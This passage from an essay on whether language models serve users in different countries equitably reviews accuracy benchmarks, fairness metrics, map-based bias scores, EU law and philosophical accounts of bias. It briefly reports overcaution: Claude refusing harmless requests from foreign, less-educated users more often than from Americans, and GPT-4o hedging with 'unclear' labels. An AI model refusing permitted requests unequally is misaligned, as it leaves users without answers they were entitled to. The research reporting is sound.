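| Llama 3.3 | Wikipedia | 88.3 | 72.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | The right article | 99.7 | 98.3 | 1.4 |

When the models are given the right article, the gap shrinks to one or two points. They can evidently read a report from Africa about as well as one from North America, so their difficulty is in knowing or finding the facts. Such a small gap hardly supports Coelho and colleagues' conclusion that models do substantially better on statements from the North in every setting.

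Access to Wikipedia made all three models less accurate overall, mainly because GPT-4o and Claude became more hesitant. GPT-4o labelled 396 of the 600 statements "unclear", which counted as wrong. An "unclear" label is less harmful than calling a false claim true, but it leaves the user without an answer, and it was more common for statements from the South. Wikipedia is also unlikely to cover a minor local rumour. A chatbot that searches the whole web might do better if someone has checked the claim and published the result.

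### Rich countries and crowded countries

Comparing countries fairly requires equally difficult questions for each. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) went further than most studies to achieve this. The researchers used map data on 201 countries and territories to generate 46,060 questions, such as how far apart two towns are or whether one area contains another, and computed the answers with a program. They grouped the places by their country's income and by the population density of their surroundings, then adjusted the scores as if every group had the same mix of question types. Without this adjustment, rich countries would have seemed harder for models, because their more detailed maps allow more of the difficult questions.

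They did most of their analysis on a subset of about 5,000 questions. When four models answered these from memory, each did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by 1.0 to 5.8 points, and better on densely populated areas than on sparsely populated ones. When the researchers repeated both comparisons on the full set, the income gap remained, at 1.1 to 3.1 points, but the density gap shrank to 0.2 points or less for three of the models and 1.1 for the fourth. The density gap was therefore probably an accident of which questions were in the subset. The income gap is not an accident of that kind, although its two results are not independent, because the full set includes the subset.

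The scores were very low. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 22.7% of the questions correctly from memory, and the others answered between 2.0% and 4.8%. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 28.8%. The models were therefore of little practical use for such questions in any country, rich or poor.

Unlike in the fact-checking study, supplying the relevant facts did not close the income gap. When the models had the facts and could run calculations, they answered between 45.3% and 61.6% of the questions correctly, and the gap between high-income and low-income countries grew to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. Böckling and colleagues point out that the models received about twice as many facts for questions about high-income countries, which may account for some of this. The tasks also differ, since a fact-checker with the right article only has to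 read it, while these questions need further calculation. Every model was least accurate on low-income countries, but a middle-income group did best, so accuracy did not simply rise with wealth.

The advantage of rich countries can also disappear or reverse on some subjects. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested models on questions that combine times and places. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best on African countries and considerably worse on North America and Oceania, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that most African countries have a single time zone and do not use daylight saving time.

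### Knowing a place and serving its people

Suppose a chatbot is less accurate about Congo than about the United States. How much worse off its Congolese users are depends on what they ask. If w(t) is the share of a group's requests that are of type t, and q(t) is the average quality of the answers to that type, then the group's utility is

U = Σ w(t) × q(t)

where the sum runs over all types of request. Suppose 20% of requests from each country are about the user's own country and the rest are about things like algebra, cooking and emails. The chatbot scores 90 on everything except Congo, where it scores 50. American users then get an average of 90, and Congolese users get 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 90 = 82. A 40-point gap in knowledge has become an 8-point gap in utility. If the chatbot instead knew both countries equally well but gave Congolese users answers that were 10 points worse on every subject,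 the gap in utility would be larger, at 10 points. A study of places would not detect it.

The shares in this example are invented, and the tests of places do not measure the real ones. Zhou and colleagues sorted their Chinese requests by task and found that nine of the ten most common categories involved writing. The other was programming. Editing a letter or fixing a program usually requires little knowledge of any country, though writing a speech for a village wedding may require a lot.

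The questions in a test also have to be ones that local people would ask. Someone in Kinshasa probably remembers who won the last presidential election, but she might want to know which documents a school requires. A model can fail at that question while doing well on national news. Someone abroad who is writing about Congo may need the model's knowledge of the election more than a local resident does.

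Tasks that involve places don't always require much knowledge of them. *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* examines how well four older models sorted English-language tweets from 19 disasters into categories such as damage or evacuation, using scores from the researchers who had collected the tweets. The models did not do best in the countries they knew best, as they should have if knowledge of a region were decisive. The earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico had the second and third highest scores (0.87 and 0.85), while several hurricanes in the United States were near the bottom.

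The type of disaster explains much of this, but the pattern also holds within a single type. Among earthquakes, the models did better on tweets about Pakistan (0.83) than on those about New Zealand (0.76). Among floods, they did about equally well on Sri Lanka and Maryland (both 0.75). The comparison is imperfect because tweets about American hurricanes named more specific places, such as streets, while about 85% of the place references in the Ecuadorian tweets named only the country. The researchers also trained the models on labelled tweets from each disaster, which may have made up for gaps left by pretraining.

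The same study found a trade-off between groups. Multilingual models tended to score higher than English-only models on knowledge of African and Asian countries, but lower on knowledge of English-speaking countries. Under the worst-off rule, this is an improvement as long as the lowest score rises, but a developer who cares only about the average would have to weigh the gains against the losses.

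An average also weights all requests equally, although some matter far more than others. A resident might ask only once which nearby hospital stocks snakebite antivenom. A wrong answer would hardly affect the average, but it could do more harm than many badly edited emails.

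## Why tests built for gender and race do not carry straight over to countries

The obvious tests for whether a model serves some countries worse than others come from work on gender and race. The best-known are demographic parity, equality of opportunity and the swap test.

### Tests made for decisions

Demographic parity requires a program to give favourable decisions to every group at the same rate. If A is a person's group and Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, the rule for groups a and b is

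P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

For example, if a bank's program approves 60% of applicants born in Canada, it must approve 60% of those born in Pakistan.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two flaws in this rule. A bank could satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chose good applicants from one and bad applicants from the other. The rule can also forbid perfect decisions. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, a bank that lent to exactly those people would break it.

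Their alternative, equality of opportunity, considers only the people who merit the favourable decision. If Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, the rule is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

If 80% of the Canadian-born applicants who would repay get a loan, then 80% of the Pakistani-born applicants who would repay must get one too.

Both formulas assume a program that sorts people into classes such as "approve" and "reject". *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that language models mostly don't do this, and Schwöbel and colleagues note that neither formula applies directly to open-ended text. A researcher could invent a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a story takes place in Uganda. But equality of opportunity would also need a value of Y for each story, and there is no fact about which stories ought to take place in Uganda.

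Refusals are an exception, because a chatbot either answers a harmless request or doesn't. Equality of opportunity then means that the chatbot answers harmless requests equally often, whichever country the user comes from. Claude failed this test in the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, refusing foreign users with little education far more often than similar Americans.

Another problem is that these measures need a target population, as Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. A bank can test its program on the people who apply to it, but a general chatbot has users in many countries who want many different things. The paper cites a 2021 proof that no non-trivial model can be fair on every population it might be used for. A program that treats Black and white job applicants in Chicago alike could still treat applicants in Delhi differently by caste.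 The title is stronger than the argument, though. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their case mathematically, and they recommend testing models for particular uses in particular settings.

### The swap test

The swap test needs neither a decision nor a correct answer. Researchers replace the group named in a text, leave everything else alone, and check that the output stays the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, write this as

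|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the program's score for text x, x′ is the text after the swap, and ε is a small tolerance. They give the example of a filter for abusive comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

For a model that generates text, researchers have to compare many outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, did this with country names, among other things. A second program rated how positive each generated text was, from 0 to 1, and they measured the distance between the ratings for two versions of a prompt:

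W = average over τ of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

Here S and S′ are the ratings before and after the swap, and τ takes every value from 0 to 1. If every text about one country scored 0.7 and every text about another scored 0.5, the two would differ only for values of τ between 0.5 and 0.7, so the distance would be 0.2.

The swap test works only if swapping the word should not change the correct output. This is usually true of "he" and "she" in a job application, but swapping one country for another can make a sensible sentence implausible. For example, "We spent a week at the beach in France" stops making sense if "France" is replaced with "Nepal", because Nepal has no coast.

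Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, unlike "That's so straight". They recommend leaving these pairs out of the test. That is practical when there are few of them, but for countries it would probably exclude most of the questions for which people need local information.

Training a model to pass the test can therefore make it worse. One method Huang and colleagues tried makes a model's internal representations of the two prompts more alike. They warn that if this is enforced too strongly, the model can learn to ignore the swapped word. It would then be perfectly fair by this measure, but it would write much the same text when asked about Peru as when asked about Japan.

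### Three kinds of request

Whether the output should change with the country depends on the request.

| Request | Should the answer change? | Is the swap test suitable? | Fair result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 × 24?" | No | Yes | Equally correct and clear answers for users everywhere |
| "When does the tax year end?" | Yes | No | The right date for each country, equally often |
| "Write a story about a wedding" | It may | Only in part | Stories of equal quality, with a reasonable spread of settings |

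The answer to the arithmetic question is 408 in every country. The test should still compare the answers for correctness and clarity rather than wording, since an explanation in Swahili will differ from one in Norwegian.

For individuals, the tax year ends on 31 December in the United States, 5 April in the United Kingdom and 30 June in Australia. A model that always answers "31 December" passes the swap test but misinforms British and Australian users, while a model that gives all three dates correctly fails it. A better test compares accuracy:

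P(correct | country a) = P(correct | country b)

Equal accuracy resembles equality of opportunity because both compare success rates among cases with a known right answer. LocQA has known local answers. A developer could also replace equal accuracy with one of the other rules for equitable utility.

For the wedding story, researchers have to compare the settings of many stories with a baseline. They can also check whether the stories are equally well written and whether the model follows a user who asks for a particular place. A swap test could still detect differences in tone, for example if weddings in Nigeria usually ended in disaster in the stories and weddings in Norway never did.

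Even a difference in tone can be appropriate. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, studied software that suggests replies to messages, such as one from someone travelling home to Serbia. They asked people in the United States whether the suggestions should depend on the country. Some wanted them to reflect the weather, time zones or local sights. One said it was better to wish someone a fun trip to a tourist destination but a safe trip to a country at war. Others thought that a person's country reveals little about what they like or why they are travelling.

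These opinions are a weak guide to what people in the countries concerned would want. One participant admitted knowing little about Serbia except that it was probably cold. The study also found that software can easily pass a swap test by suggesting nothing. The software offered no replies to some messages, including those with the vast majority of the 226 country names.

### Tests that reward the right differences

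Most fairness tests would not penalise a model for ignoring differences that matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 37 fairness benchmarks found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. The researchers built an alternative that mixes questions where two groups differ with questions where they don't. One asks whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, and "roughly equal" is among the options. They use two scores:

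DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the groups differ, A is the number of answers that name the right group, B the number that name the wrong group, and C the number that say "no difference". For questions where the groups do not differ, D and E are the numbers of answers that name each group.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions where the groups differ and 100 where they don't. On the first 100, it chooses the right group 60 times, the wrong group 10 times, and "no difference" 30 times. On the second 100, it chooses a group 20 times. Its DiffAware score is 60/100, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would pass a swap test but have a DiffAware score of zero.

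Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Telling the models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case, and some models stopped giving correct factual answers they had given before.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a difference between the groups mattered and then answer the question. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could similarly have a model first decide whether the answer depends on the country. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because it covered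 questions about values, such as affirmative action, but not factual ones. Correcting the models' first decision also did not always improve their final answers.

### Countries as units

Tests for gender often compare two groups of similar size. Countries differ so much in size that the choice of average can determine the result. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly for a country of 1,450 million people and 50% for each of ten countries of 2 million. Weighted by population, its accuracy is

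(1,450 × 90% + 20 × 50%) / 1,470 ≈ 89.5%

If each country counts equally, it is

(90% + 10 × 50%) / 11 ≈ 53.6%

The weighting also affects which improvements look worthwhile.

| Accuracy | Average by population | Average by country |
|---|---|---|
| Large country 90%, small countries 50% | 89.5% | 53.6% |
| Large country 90%, small countries 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Large country 91%, small countries 50% | 90.4% | 53.7% |

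A developer who weights by population would gain more from one extra point in the large country than from 40 extra points in all the small ones. Weighting every country equally has the opposite problem, because a person in a small country counts 725 times as much as a person in the large one. Publishing both averages and each country's figure avoids hiding either problem.

The number of countries also causes a problem, because a test that reports only the largest gap between them could show serious unfairness where there is none. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of about 195 countries, and researchers ask it 100 questions about each. Each measured accuracy would typically be off by about four points, and the best and worst countries would probably be more than 20 points apart purely by chance.

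A country's average can also hide differences within it. In the large country, 80% of people might speak the main language and get 97% accuracy, while the rest get 62%. The national figure would still be 90%, but 290 million people, more than 14 times the combined population of the ten small countries, would get much worse answers.

### Location, nationality, language and culture

A person's location, nationality, language and culture can each be tied to a different country. A Brazilian living in Lisbon rents her flat under Portuguese law, but the visa she needs for a holiday depends on her nationality. She may want answers in Brazilian Portuguese, and her wedding plans may follow Brazilian customs, Portuguese ones or neither.

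A swap test changes only what the researchers write in the prompt. Replacing "I live in Portugal" with "I live in Brazil" tests location, while replacing "I am Portuguese" with "I am Brazilian" tests nationality. Translating the prompt changes the language and may also change the location and nationality the model infers. Lucy and colleagues note that tests like these show how a system responds to features of a text, which may differ from how it treats members of a group.

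Removing the clues altogether does not solve the problem. Anthis and colleagues discuss a sentence about Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she comes from Portugal. The reader can infer that she probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" would hide her origin but make the sentence pointless.

### Measuring bias on a map

A test can use locations instead of countries as its unit. In *GEOBS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) put each test item on a map and mark whether the model got it right. They then measure how much the map differs from a reference pattern that they consider unbiased. Any such score depends on the map, the reference pattern and the measure of difference.

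For their new scores, they take all the points within a certain distance of a centre and divide this neighbourhood into patches. The patches can be squares, rings around the centre or sectors like slices of a cake. The score of a neighbourhood is

score = Σ (n_k / n) × KL(h ‖ h_k)

where n is the number of points in the neighbourhood, n_k the number in patch k, h the shares of right and wrong answers in the whole neighbourhood, and h_k the shares in the patch. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the erasure score also draws on.

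Suppose a neighbourhood has 200 photographs, and a model classifies 80% correctly in the western half and 20% in the eastern half. Its accuracy across the whole neighbourhood is 50%, and the score is about 0.22. If the researchers split the same neighbourhood into north and south instead, accuracy could be 50% in both halves, and the score would be zero. Geographers have long known that the choice of boundaries can change the result, which is partly why Wang, Wu and colleagues use several kinds of patch.

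When the scores were applied to image models, higher accuracy did not mean less bias. CROMA was more accurate than SatMAE on three of four collections of satellite images, but its errors had a stronger geographic pattern on all four.

GeoBS is poorly suited to comparing countries or continents because it compares each patch only with its own neighbourhood, which had a radius of roughly 60 to 1,300 kilometres in the experiments. If a model were right 90% of the time throughout Europe and 50% throughout Africa, accuracy would be even within nearly every neighbourhood, and the overall score would be close to zero. To avoid infinite values, the calculation also omits neighbourhoods where the model got everything right or everything wrong, so a region where it got everything wrong would not count towards the score.

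A map does not remove the problem of weighting either. By default, a neighbourhood with more test items counts for more, although users can weight by area, population or GDP instead. The method also works only on items with a location and a right answer, which excludes text such as a story about a wedding.

### Decision models

*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) extended this approach to decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. Developers use them to sort, grade and route things, so they are closer to the loan programs for which researchers devised demographic parity and equality of opportunity.

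Wongso and colleagues changed the map scores to make models of different accuracy easier to compare. A model that is wrong almost everywhere can get a high score on one of the older measures, wherever its few right answers are. So they shuffle the right and wrong marks among the locations, recalculate the score, and subtract the new score from the original. The result should be about zero if the errors have no geographic pattern.

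On everyday photographs, four decision models were right 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an older image classifier, but their errors were three to five times as clustered as the older classifier's. This is weak evidence of differences between countries, since most of the photographs came from the United States. On one of the two collections of species photographs, the decision models' errors were less clustered than the older classifier's.

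A second task shows how the same test can suit one question about places and not another. Six decision models rated 2,000 locations on objective topics, such as temperature, and on five subjective ones, such as how intelligent the residents are. Temperature ratings should vary by place, so the researchers compared them with real data. Nothing about a location justifies rating its residents as less intelligent, so they expected these ratings not to depend on place, as in a swap test. All six models rated places with worse living conditions lower on all five subjective topics.

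The score for the subjective topics came from Manvi and colleagues and multiplies a correlation by the spread of the ratings. GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero for intelligence because it rated almost every place about 5.0. But the small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality, so its ranking of places was biased. This would hardly matter to someone reading a single rating, but it could matter a great deal if a program used the ratings to pick the top ten places, because only their order would count.

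### What the law recognises

Discrimination law protects people rather than countries. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies the same rule to lenders. A program that turned down creditworthy applicants because they were born in Pakistan could break the law, whereas a model that rarely mentions Pakistan in stories has not denied anyone a job or a loan.

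The law also separates some of the meanings of "country". In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself discrimination by national origin. US guidelines, however, extend national origin to a group's cultural and linguistic characteristics. Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, while the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers ethnic origin but not differences of treatment based on nationality.

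Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data used for high-risk AI systems to take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the developer intends the system to work, as far as the system's purpose requires. A program that ranks job applicants in Portugal, for example, might need data that includes Portuguese qualifications. This is almost the reverse of a swap test, because developers must pay attention to place. But the rule covers data rather than outputs, and a chatbot that writes stories is not normally a high-risk system.

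The requirement does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the 2027 date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

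## Does favouritism make a model unfair?

Faisal and Anastasopoulos illustrate the danger of favouritism with a native Spanish speaker in Peru who uses a language model to write training data for another program. She prompts it in the local variety of Spanish. If the model favours powerful countries, they argue, its text will probably favour them too and fail to reflect the Peruvian setting she wants.

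The example contains an argument that they don't set out in steps. One way to rebuild it is:

1. The model names some countries too often.
2. This pushes the user's own surroundings out of the text.
3. The text is therefore less useful to her.
4. A model ought to be equitably useful to all its intended users.

So the model is unfair.

The argument's steps don't specify what the text is "less useful" than. It could be less useful than it would have been without the skew, or less useful than what the same model writes for an American with the same job. The conclusion needs the second comparison, because equitable utility concerns differences between users. A model would not be unfair if it wrote equally poor training data for Lima and Chicago, though it would still be a bad model.

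### Too often by which standard?

Whether a model names a country too often is best judged against the text the user's task calls for. If a user wants invented complaints to a phone company in Lima, the baseline is real complaints to that company, and text full of American and French places clearly doesn't resemble them. Someone could instead use the world's English speakers as the baseline and deny that the model names any country too often, since the American share of the generated text was below the American share of those speakers.

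But a model with no favouritism could fail it too. Peru has about 0.4% of the world's people, so a model that named countries exactly in proportion to population would set about four of every 1,000 complaints there. The user's main problem is that the model doesn't adapt to her, and evening out its country shares would not solve that.

Favouritism could still make it harder for the model to adapt. Suppose the model works like an ideal guesser, which combines how common each country is in its text with how well each country fits the prompt:

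P(Peru | prompt) / P(US | prompt) = [P(Peru) / P(US)] × [P(prompt | Peru) / P(prompt | US)]

Suppose also that a skewed model starts out 100 times as likely to write about the United States as about Peru, while a model that follows population starts out ten times as likely. The table shows the probability of Peru if these are the only two possible countries. The clue strengths are invented.

| Clue in the prompt | How many times better it fits Peru | Skewed model | Model that follows population |
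|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 9% |
| A local turn of phrase | 50 | 33% | 83% |
| The word "Peru" | 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

Both models usually write about the United States when the prompt gives no clue to the country, and nearly always write about Peru when the prompt names it. The skew matters most when the prompt only hints at the country. The user in the example gives such a hint by writing in Peruvian Spanish, so this is the most plausible way for favouritism to hurt her, although real models needn't behave like ideal guessers.

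### Hinting at Peru and naming it

The hint works only if the model recognises it. According to *It's the same but not the same* (2025), models identified the Spanish of Spain best and failed to recognise characteristic grammar of the Andean variety, which many Peruvians speak. They also did badly on Mexican Spanish, although it has far more speakers than the Spanish of Spain. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on 934 vocabulary items, such as the different words for "car", and also found differences between countries. If a model can't tell Peruvian Spanish from other kinds, a Peruvian user's prompt contains no usable clue. The model then serves her badly because it knows too little about her dialect, whatever share it gives each country.

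She could solve much of this by writing "Peru" in the prompt. In the 2022 experiment, naming a country usually influenced the text more than steering the neurons did. The experiment also differs from the example it was supposed to support, because every prompt named a country and none of the eight languages was Spanish.

More recent models seem able to write local text on request. In *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025), native speakers judged samples of 50 stories in Javanese and 50 in Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, and found those by GPT-4o and Claude about as culturally appropriate as those by human writers. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) tested almost exactly what the Peruvian user wants to do, with Indonesian and Sundanese instead of Spanish. GPT-4 Turbo wrote relevant question-and-answer data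 in both languages, but with less cultural depth than human writers.

These results don't fully apply to Peru. Most people who speak Javanese or Sundanese live in Indonesia, so the language is a strong clue to the place. Spanish is a much weaker clue because about 20 countries use it as a main language.

Naming the country also has drawbacks. Veselovsky and colleagues found that it can make stories more stereotyped, and it is an extra step that an American user may never need to take. Some software doesn't allow it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) point out in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* that people who use autocomplete in an email program or word processor cannot give instructions to the underlying model. The claim that favouritism crowds out the user's surroundings is therefore more convincing for autocomplete than for a chatbot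 that takes instructions.

### Is the text less useful?

Faisal and Anastasopoulos assumed that geographically skewed text would be less useful, but they did not test this. The effect of the skew depends on the task. Suppose a phone company in Lima wants a program that sorts complaints into billing, coverage and broken equipment. A complaint about a doubled bill is about equally useful for training whether the customer lives in Lima or Miami, so the skew may do no harm. But if the program has to send technicians to the right district, it needs examples that mention Miraflores and San Juan de Lurigancho, which complaints from Miami don't provide.

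The user can also generate extra complaints and discard those not set in Peru. If a share s of the complaints is set in Peru and she needs N of them, she has to generate about N/s. With a share of 20%, she would generate 5,000 complaints to keep 1,000. That costs little with a cheap model, although she also needs a way to pick out the right ones. She then loses time and money rather than ending up with worse data, which is still unfair if an American can skip the extra work.

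Agarwal and colleagues come closer to measuring such a loss. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned them to write with or without autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, with a minimum of 50 words each time. Those with autocomplete saw a suggestion whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, and could accept it with a single key.

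The suggestions made both groups more efficient, but the Americans gained more. They also made the Indians write more like Americans, to the point of describing their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The design is right for the argument about fairness because it compares what the two groups gain from the same system. In symbols, with U for how well a group does, the difference is

(U_US, with AI − U_US, without AI) − (U_India, with AI − U_India, without AI)

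If Indians simply wrote more slowly than Americans in this kind of test, with or without AI, the subtraction would remove that difference.

However, the experiment doesn't show that favouritism caused the smaller gain, because it varied whether people saw suggestions, not which countries the suggestions mentioned. Indian participants may have gained less because GPT-4o suggested American celebrities, or because its phrasing did not suit their English. Three of the four topics also concern things that differ between cultures, so the gap might be smaller for a report on quarterly sales.

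To show that favouritism itself makes text less useful, researchers would have to change only the countries it mentions. They could have a model write a set of complaints for a phone company in Lima and another for one in Chicago, then make a second version of each set, changing only the places to match those in real complaints. They would train a program on each version and test it on real complaints from the same city. The results in the table are invented.

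| Training text | Accuracy in Lima | Accuracy in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 78% | 88% |
| With the places corrected | 86% | 88% |
| Real complaints | 90% | 90% |

In this example, the program is ten percentage points less accurate in Lima, and correcting the places removes eight of those points. Favouritism would explain most of the gap, and the other two points would have some other cause, such as the model's poorer performance in local Spanish. If correcting the places raised accuracy in Lima only to 79%, the argument from favouritism would largely fail, even though the program would still serve the user in Lima less well. It would also help to repeat the test with a prompt that names the city, because a gap that disappears when the user adds one word is a much smaller problem.

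### What a developer owes to users

Even a clear result of this kind would not show that the model is unfair without a moral premise. Faisal and Anastasopoulos state theirs as a belief about what "intended users" should get. A Peruvian has a reasonable claim to be an intended user of BLOOM, because its developers included Spanish among its training languages. But GPT-2's training text was overwhelmingly English, so a Peruvian has little reason to complain about its Spanish.

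In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use the term "transfer context bias" for what happens when someone uses a system outside the setting its developers had in mind. A self-driving car designed for American roads would do badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. Danks and London accept that one could see this as the user's bias rather than the algorithm's. But a developer that sells the car in Britain can't escape responsibility so easily, and neither can a company that sells a chatbot in Peru.

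It is also unclear how much a developer owes to the people it does intend to serve. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* challenges the assumption that it must owe them equality. The paper considers a bank whose algorithm gives fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after accounting for income, assets, education and credit history, but discrimination at school and work helped cause the differences in those factors. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased, because they disagree about justice.

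According to the paper, to call an algorithm biased in public debate is to demand that someone fix it, compensate people or restrict its use. Such a demand is permissible only if nobody could reject it after reasoning flawlessly from equally good evidence. The paper argues that most accounts of algorithmic bias fail this test because they assume that justice requires equality and that contributing to an unjust situation in any way is wrong. By this reasoning, the demand for equitable utility would also fail if "equitable" means "equal".

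One reply is that people can reasonably reject the test itself. It settles reasonable disagreements in favour of the least demanding moral view, and someone who cares about equality has no obvious reason to accept that. Another reply is to replace the premise with a weaker one. A company that advertises a model to Peruvians for writing local text owes them a model that can do it, or a warning that it can't. People who reject equality can accept this premise because it requires only honesty. But it leads to a different conclusion. The company does nothing wrong if the model meets the advertised standard in Peru, even if it performs far better in the United States.

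### Skew without unfairness and unfairness without skew

An answer can heavily favour some countries without being unfair to anyone. If a student in Lima asks for the world's largest film exporters, a correct list will include the United States and leave out Peru. Adding Peru for balance would make the answer worse for everyone, including her.

A critic could object that this isn't favouritism, since the list names the right countries for the question. That objection is harder to make if a programmer in Lima needs filler text to check a web page's layout and the model writes 20 paragraphs about Japan. The model then names Japan too often by almost any baseline. But the programmer only wants to see where the lines break, and the text shows him that as well as it would show someone in Tokyo.

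A model could name every country in proportion to its population and still serve users in some countries worse than others. For example, a shopkeeper in Arequipa, Peru, might ask how much sales tax to add and get Argentina's general rate of 21% instead of Peru's 18%. If shopkeepers in Argentina get the right answer, the model serves Peruvians worse, but counting how often it names each country would not reveal this.

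Favouritism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for unfair service, though the two could have a common cause. A model that learned from little text about Peru may rarely mention the country and also know little about its taxes. A low count of mentions would then be a reason to check how well the model serves Peruvians, but it would not itself make the service unfair.

### Why a bias need not be a wrong

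Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. By this definition, a model can be biased without being unfair. In their example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from a statistical standard, women's share of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on further facts, such as whether there is a history of discrimination.

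An algorithm can therefore be biased by one standard and not by another. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh roads might have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but a large one relative to the United States. Danks and London conclude that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative unless one also says which standard it departs from, by how much, and whether the departure is objectionable.

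Kelly (2022) develops a similar account in the book *Bias*. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A loaded coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, but calling it biased is not a criticism. It is a criticism to call a judge biased for departing from a norm of impartiality by favouring one race. Kelly also argues that morality and rationality sometimes require people to be biased.

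On this view, a text can be both biased and right. A thousand complaints set almost entirely in Lima would be far out of proportion to world population, but they are what the Peruvian user should get. Nobody has a general duty to mention countries in proportion to population, so failing to do so is not in itself wrong.

Kelly's definition of bias may be too broad. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always mistakes one type of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The referee is biased on Kelly's account because the mistakes depart systematically from the rules, but the reviewer thinks most people would call such a referee incompetent. Similarly, a model that gave every country's sales tax as three percentage points too high would make a systematic error without favouring anyone. Its users would have good reason to complain about its quality but not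 its fairness.

Philosophers also dispute whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea. Kelly, replying in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises a more practical worry, that people will hear an accusation even when a researcher intends only a description. This worry applies even more to "favouritism", which in everyday English already means unfair preference. A paper that uses the word for a count of country names can seem to have established unfairness before anyone has examined how the model affects users.

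Statistical skews can still matter morally. Stinson (2025) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that statistical bias can result in morally important bias. In the Peruvian example, this happens only if the skew makes the model less useful to the user or if leaving Peru out does harm in some other way.

### Harm to people who are not worse served

Leaving people out of a text may harm them even if it makes no difference to any user. This objection to favouritism doesn't depend on the claims about utility, and it can apply to people who never use the model. It also fits one part of the 2022 definition of geographic fairness, which requires users' geographic characteristics to be "well-represented".

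*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain why the behaviour they measured was harmful. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some justified studying stereotypes by their imagined effects on tasks such as screening job applications, but did not measure those effects. The Peruvian example has the same weakness, since it justifies counting country names by an unmeasured loss to a user.

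The categories used by Blodgett and colleagues also show how easily the two questions are confused. One category includes both differences in how well a system performs for different groups and language that misrepresents how common those groups are in the population. Blodgett and colleagues combined the two because most of the papers didn't make clear which one they meant.

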